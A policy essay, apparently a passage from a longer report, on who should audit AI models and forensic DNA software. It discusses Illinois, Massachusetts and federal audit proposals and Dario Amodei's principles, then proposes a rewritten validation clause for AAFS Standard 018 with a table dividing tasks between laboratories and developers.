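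Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company will have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but should normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The report must also list the people involved in the audit and describe any conflicts of interest they have, which would help readers judge social ties of the kind critics have raised about METR.

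According to Latham & Watkins, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company the audit rule covers has $500 million in annual revenue, and $3 million is 0.6% of that. Publicity about a bad report may worry the largest companies more than the fine.

### The Massachusetts proposal and federal drafts

The Massachusetts Senate has approved a provision that would fill the gap left by Illinois by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of a larger economic development bill and may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version has no AI provisions and that the two chambers were still negotiating on 3 December. If they don't agree by 5 January 2027, the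 bill lapses.

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. DLA Piper writes that developers would hire these auditors themselves. Licensing would let a regulator exclude incompetent auditors, which the Illinois law doesn't provide for, but developers would still choose among the licensed ones. A company can comply with the Illinois law by following federal rules instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds them equivalent. The federal rules would have to include independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

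None of these measures covers the organisations that use frontier models. A hospital that builds a diagnostic assistant on a frontier model would receive more information about catastrophic risks, but it would have no new duty to find out how often the assistant is wrong about its patients.

### Dario Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outsiders a much larger part in audits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of the whole field. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes who would do what.

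The company would assess risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would then test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Embedded evaluators would have roughly an employee's access to the company's safety practices, as METR's team now has at Anthropic by voluntary agreement. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

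This approach divides tasks that Illinois leaves largely to the company. The developer would still assess its own models, but others would test them, including before release, and only the government could decide that a risk was too great for the public to bear.

The proposal goes beyond Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommended that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. That would leave the choice of evaluator with the developer. A government licence would provide some protection against weak evaluators, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors also had certificates. A law based on the proposal would also need to settle who assigns the testers and who pays them. If the same few organisations both tested models under licence and worked inside the companies, somebody would have to check whether they had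 grown too close to those companies.

Amodei argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well. This is a good argument against voluntary schemes such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign.

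Amodei also runs Anthropic, which the law would regulate and which could benefit if expensive rules slowed down its smaller rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic, so the same objection applies to them. The objection is stronger against the limits on the pace of research, which could protect companies that are already ahead, than against outside testing. Mandatory tests would expose Anthropic's models to examiners it hadn't chosen, and the government could use the results to stop a release.

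Congress may not pass AI regulation soon, even though Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override it was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. Without a federal law, the first state-required outside audits of frontier developers will be in Illinois in 2028.

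## How to write a standard that assigns audit duties

A standards body can revise its own standards without waiting for legislators, who may take years to settle who audits AI. The AAFS Standards Board began revising Standard 018 in September 2025 and could use the revision to specify who must test DNA software. Jin and colleagues advise anyone drafting such a standard to name the actors and their duties, state the minimum each must do, and require the intermediate steps on which other requirements depend.

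### Actors, minimum activities and intermediate steps

Assigning a duty to the laboratory achieves little if the verb is weak. Standard 018 requires studies to "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, which a laboratory can do without counting the resulting errors. Jin and colleagues recommend that drafters work out the least a laboratory could do to satisfy each sentence, then decide whether that would be enough.

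What is being tested also needs a better definition. Standard 018 defines a probabilistic genotyping system as "software, or software and hardware", which leaves out the analyst. It also puts performance and user inputs in separate clauses, so a laboratory can comply by testing each separately, as Palm Beach and Maryland did. A single requirement to measure error rates with inputs chosen by the laboratory's analysts would fix this.

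A standard can specify minimum activities in detail. The clause on representative samples lists the number of contributors, their proportions and the amount of DNA, but not shared alleles. Only Colorado and Maryland made mixtures specifically from relatives, although such mixtures are common in casework and more likely to produce false inclusions.

Several other requirements depend on a step that the drafters left out:

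| Wording in Standard 018 | Step to add |
|---|---|
| Samples represent the casework the laboratory intends to analyse | The laboratory writes down that range |
| Validation shows that a process meets its "predetermined specifications" | The laboratory sets the specifications before testing |
| Internal validation determines the system's "limitations" | The laboratory lists them and stops using the software beyond them |
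| The laboratory performs "sufficient" studies | The laboratory explains how it decided what was enough |
| "It is incumbent upon" laboratories to keep results for third parties | The laboratory "shall" record specified details of samples and results |

These steps would also help assessors. Jin and colleagues could not properly check whether the test samples matched each laboratory's intended casework, because no laboratory had stated its range.

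### The case for flexible wording

A rule that all laboratories must test five-person mixtures would waste the time of a laboratory that interprets only two-person mixtures. Jin and colleagues accept that detailed rules can prevent sensible judgements. They would instead require each laboratory to state its own range and definition of acceptable performance, without prescribing either.

A laboratory could then choose a generous limit, such as 30% false exclusions. That is a weakness, but the limit would be on record, and a defence lawyer could ask the laboratory to justify it.

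A stated limit also defines "sufficient" without the standard having to fix a sample size. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10%, a laboratory needs at least 29 independent samples without an error, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If it finds any errors, it needs more samples.

Another objection is that detailed rules become outdated quickly. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year OpenAI gave ChatGPT new underlying models and the ability to handle images. They also cite AutoGPT and similar programs, which in early 2023 combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. No internal audit had anticipated this. Manheim and colleagues conclude that fixed audit standards are harmful, and want a standing board to keep the standards up to date.

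DNA software changes more slowly, but Standard 018 was five years old before its revision began. Such delays are a strong argument against putting a fixed list of tests in a standard, but a much weaker one against naming who has each duty. A laboratory's analysts will still use the program when a new version comes out. If a future program estimated the number of contributors itself, a rule about "every input that analysts choose" would still cover the remaining choices. Drafters could therefore put duties in the standard and lists of technical tests in a separate document that they can revise more often.

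Strict wording may also discourage adoption. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to use a standard that suits their work. Staged adoption would help. Texas laboratories adopted Standard 018 before they met all of it, and the Texas Forensic Science Commission published a list of the provisions they had not yet met. Outsiders can learn more from such a list than from full compliance with a vague clause.

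### Standards that fit existing practice

Wording that suits every laboratory can also protect poor practice. Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan (2020), in *Vacuous standards*, criticise standards whose few, often vague requirements take little effort to meet and would not ensure scientifically valid results. Their examples are two standards on bloodstain analysis from the AAFS Standards Board. One, ANSI/ASB 030, requires only that laboratories have a series of written procedures, and lets them decide almost all of the content. Morrison and colleagues argue that having no standard would be better, because courts may mistake compliance for validity.

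Standard 018, which is not among their examples, is more demanding than ANSI/ASB 030. It requires tests on mixtures of known composition, including poor-quality samples. Jin and colleagues still ask whether the standard was meant to improve practice or to legitimise it, because four of the five reports they examined could comply with it even though they were not written to meet it.

An innocent explanation is that the drafters may have written down what good laboratories already did, which would still force weaker ones to improve. The five reports are not enough to tell whether this is what happened, because weaker laboratories are probably less likely to publish. But the four laboratories rarely set clear acceptance limits in advance, and the standard did not address this weakness.

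This is a better reason to tighten Standard 018 than to withdraw it. If it were withdrawn, courts could still consult the FBI's rules and other guidelines, but laboratories would lose an explicit statement that the developer's validation cannot replace their own.

Mohammed and colleagues responded to the criticism in 2021. According to *Reply to Response to Vacuous standards* (Morrison, Neumann, Geoghegan and eight others, 2021), their response described the Board's procedures and argued that consensus produces "more robust, useful, and perhaps even more scientifically advanced standards". The critics answered that agreement does not make a standard valid, and that the response had not addressed the content of the bloodstain standards. They are right that a good procedure can produce a bad standard, but consensus has a practical advantage because laboratories are more likely to follow rules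 they helped to write.

The critics' proposals would improve Standard 018. The critics want validation to cover the whole method, including the practitioner if the result depends on that person. They want someone to set the acceptance criteria beforehand and to keep both the criteria and the true answers from the practitioner. They also want enough trials to support the claimed performance. For example, 100 errors in 1,000 trials and one error in ten both give an error rate of 10%, but the first result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 12%, and the second with anything from 0.3% to 44.5%.

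Yet *Vacuous standards*, like Standard 018, uses the passive voice without naming who must act. One of its eight proposed requirements is that "the method as a whole shall be validated", and none of the eight specifies who must run the validation study or set the criteria. If a standards body adopted the whole list, a developer could still do both.

### A rewritten clause

Clause 4.1.3 of Standard 018 begins: "Internal validation studies shall address the following: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, and precision." Accuracy here means only agreement with another calculation, so a laboratory could report perfect accuracy even if its analysts regularly miscounted contributors. A useful rewrite of the clause has to cover both the calculation and errors in the whole process.

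The following version is an illustration, and no standards body has proposed it. It leaves out precision, which would need repeated runs of the same data.

1. Design: Before testing, the laboratory's technical leader (or equivalent) shall write a plan that lists the sample types the laboratory intends to interpret, how many of each it will test and why that number is enough. The plan shall define false inclusions and false exclusions and set the highest acceptable rate of each for every sample type.
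2. Samples: Someone who will not interpret the samples shall prepare them from people with known DNA profiles. The laboratory shall process them with its casework equipment and methods.
3. Analysts' choices: Analysts who will use the software in casework shall choose the number of contributors and every other input that they would choose in a real case. They shall not know the composition of the samples or the acceptance limits, and shall record their choices before anyone runs the software.
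4. Running the software: The laboratory, or an organisation named in its report, shall run the software with those inputs and keep every output, including failed runs. If another organisation does this, the laboratory shall repeat one run in five, chosen at random. The analysts shall then review all the results and record any they would reject in casework.
5. Calculation: For single-person and simple two-person samples, the laboratory shall check the likelihood ratios with a method that does not use the developer's tools.
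6. Judgement: A qualified person who does not work for the developer, did not choose the software and did not interpret the samples shall compare the results with the limits. The laboratory shall not use the software in casework on sample types that exceeded a limit or that it did not test.
7. Signature: The technical leader shall approve the report and sign a statement of who performed each task.

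The random repeats in the fourth item guard against mistakes or selective reporting by whoever runs the software. If five of 100 results were wrong, repeating 20 would reveal at least one of them about two thirds of the time, and repeating ten about 42% of the time, provided the errors were larger than the program's normal variation between runs.

### Three acceptable divisions of labour and one that fails

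A laboratory could follow this clause without doing everything itself. The first three arrangements in the table are acceptable:

| Task | Laboratory works alone | Developer runs the software | Neighbouring laboratory helps | Developer interprets the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan and limits | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory, with advice | Laboratory |
| Prepare the mixtures | Laboratory | Laboratory | Neighbour | Laboratory |
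| Make the analysts' choices | Laboratory's analysts | Laboratory's analysts | Laboratory's analysts | Developer's staff |
| Run the software | Laboratory | Developer | Neighbour | Developer |
| Judge the results | Uninvolved scientist at the laboratory | Uninvolved scientist at the laboratory | Uninvolved scientist at the neighbour | Developer's staff |
| Approve and sign | Technical leader | Technical leader | Technical leader | Technical leader |
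| Outcome | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Fails |

The arrangement in the last column could pass under a lenient reading of the present standard, because the laboratory supplies the samples and its technical leader signs. It fails under the rewritten clause on both the analysts' choices and the judgement. Adding an independent judge would not make it pass, because the developer's staff would still have made the analysts' choices.

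Help from a neighbour is especially useful to a laboratory with only two or three analysts, because whoever mixed the samples would know the answers. The clause would still require analysts' time, which may be hard for a small laboratory to spare. The laboratory could reduce the work by planning to interpret fewer types of sample.

### What a laboratory may take from the developer

A standard that limits the developer's role should also specify which help is acceptable, or cautious laboratories may refuse help they need. Continuing the illustration, a laboratory could accept:

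- the developmental validation of the same software version, with its data, as evidence about the code and mathematics
- test files with known answers, to check the installation
- recommended settings, if the laboratory verifies them on fresh data
- error rates from other laboratories, as a comparison with its own
- computing, training, technical advice and report templates

It could not accept the developer's choice of samples, analysts' inputs, acceptance limits, final judgement or signature in place of its own.

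The report should also have a compulsory disclosure line, such as "Developer involvement: the developer ran the software on all 120 samples and supplied the report template. Laboratory staff selected the samples, chose the inputs, set the limits and judged the results." A laboratory that received no help would have to write "none", so that readers would not have to guess from a missing line or a copyright notice whether the developer was involved. The laboratory should repeat the line in any statement of compliance it gives to a court.

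### The revision of Standard 018

The formal notice of the revision appeared on 12 September 2025. OSAC's December 2025 bulletin describes the planned scope as requirements "for forensic DNA testing laboratories" for validating the software, and for developing and verifying the protocol they will use in casework. This identifies laboratories as the audience but does not specify who must run the tests. The AAFS Standards Board also addressed the 2020 edition to laboratories, but did not say who must run its main experiments.

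The Board does not appear to have released a draft of the revision. In November 2026 its website still listed the 2020 edition as the published version, and the revision was not on NIST's list of forensic standards open for comment. When a draft appears, anyone who wants it to say who must audit should ask in the first round, because in later rounds the Board accepts comments only on passages it has changed.

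The Board is also revising Standard 038, which covers internal validation of all forensic DNA methods. Its planned scope is validation "within a forensic DNA laboratory", which, like "within the laboratory" in Standard 018, leaves open who must perform the validation. Adding "by" to both standards would be a small change, but they would still have to specify which tasks a laboratory may hand over.

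### ASTM's planned standard on AI in forensic science

ASTM International, another standards body, began work in August 2025 on a standard for governing AI in forensic science (WK96121). ASTM's *New Practice for Establishing Governance for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) states that forensic laboratories have no minimum requirements for setting up AI systems. Under the draft scope, the standard would set "minimum criteria" for forensic science providers that write governance documents, including on roles and accountability. The scope does not assign any duty to developers or outside auditors, or specify whether DNA-interpretation software counts as AI.

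ASTM has not published the draft text, and WK96121 was also missing from NIST's November list. The scope is promising because it mentions roles, but it focuses on governance documents. If ASTM required a laboratory only to have a document about roles, the laboratory could comply by assigning all its testing to the developer. The standard would then resemble ANSI/ASB 030, the bloodstain standard that requires written procedures but hardly specifies their content.

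The makeup of the drafting committee may affect the standard. In September 2026 OSAC reported that ASTM's forensic committee wanted more members from regulators, the courts, manufacturers and service providers. Manufacturers know what help they can realistically offer, but they also have an interest in how much testing they may take over. ASTM's invitation does not mention defence lawyers, whom Jin and colleagues particularly want involved in drafting because they are likely to press for fuller records than laboratories would choose to keep.
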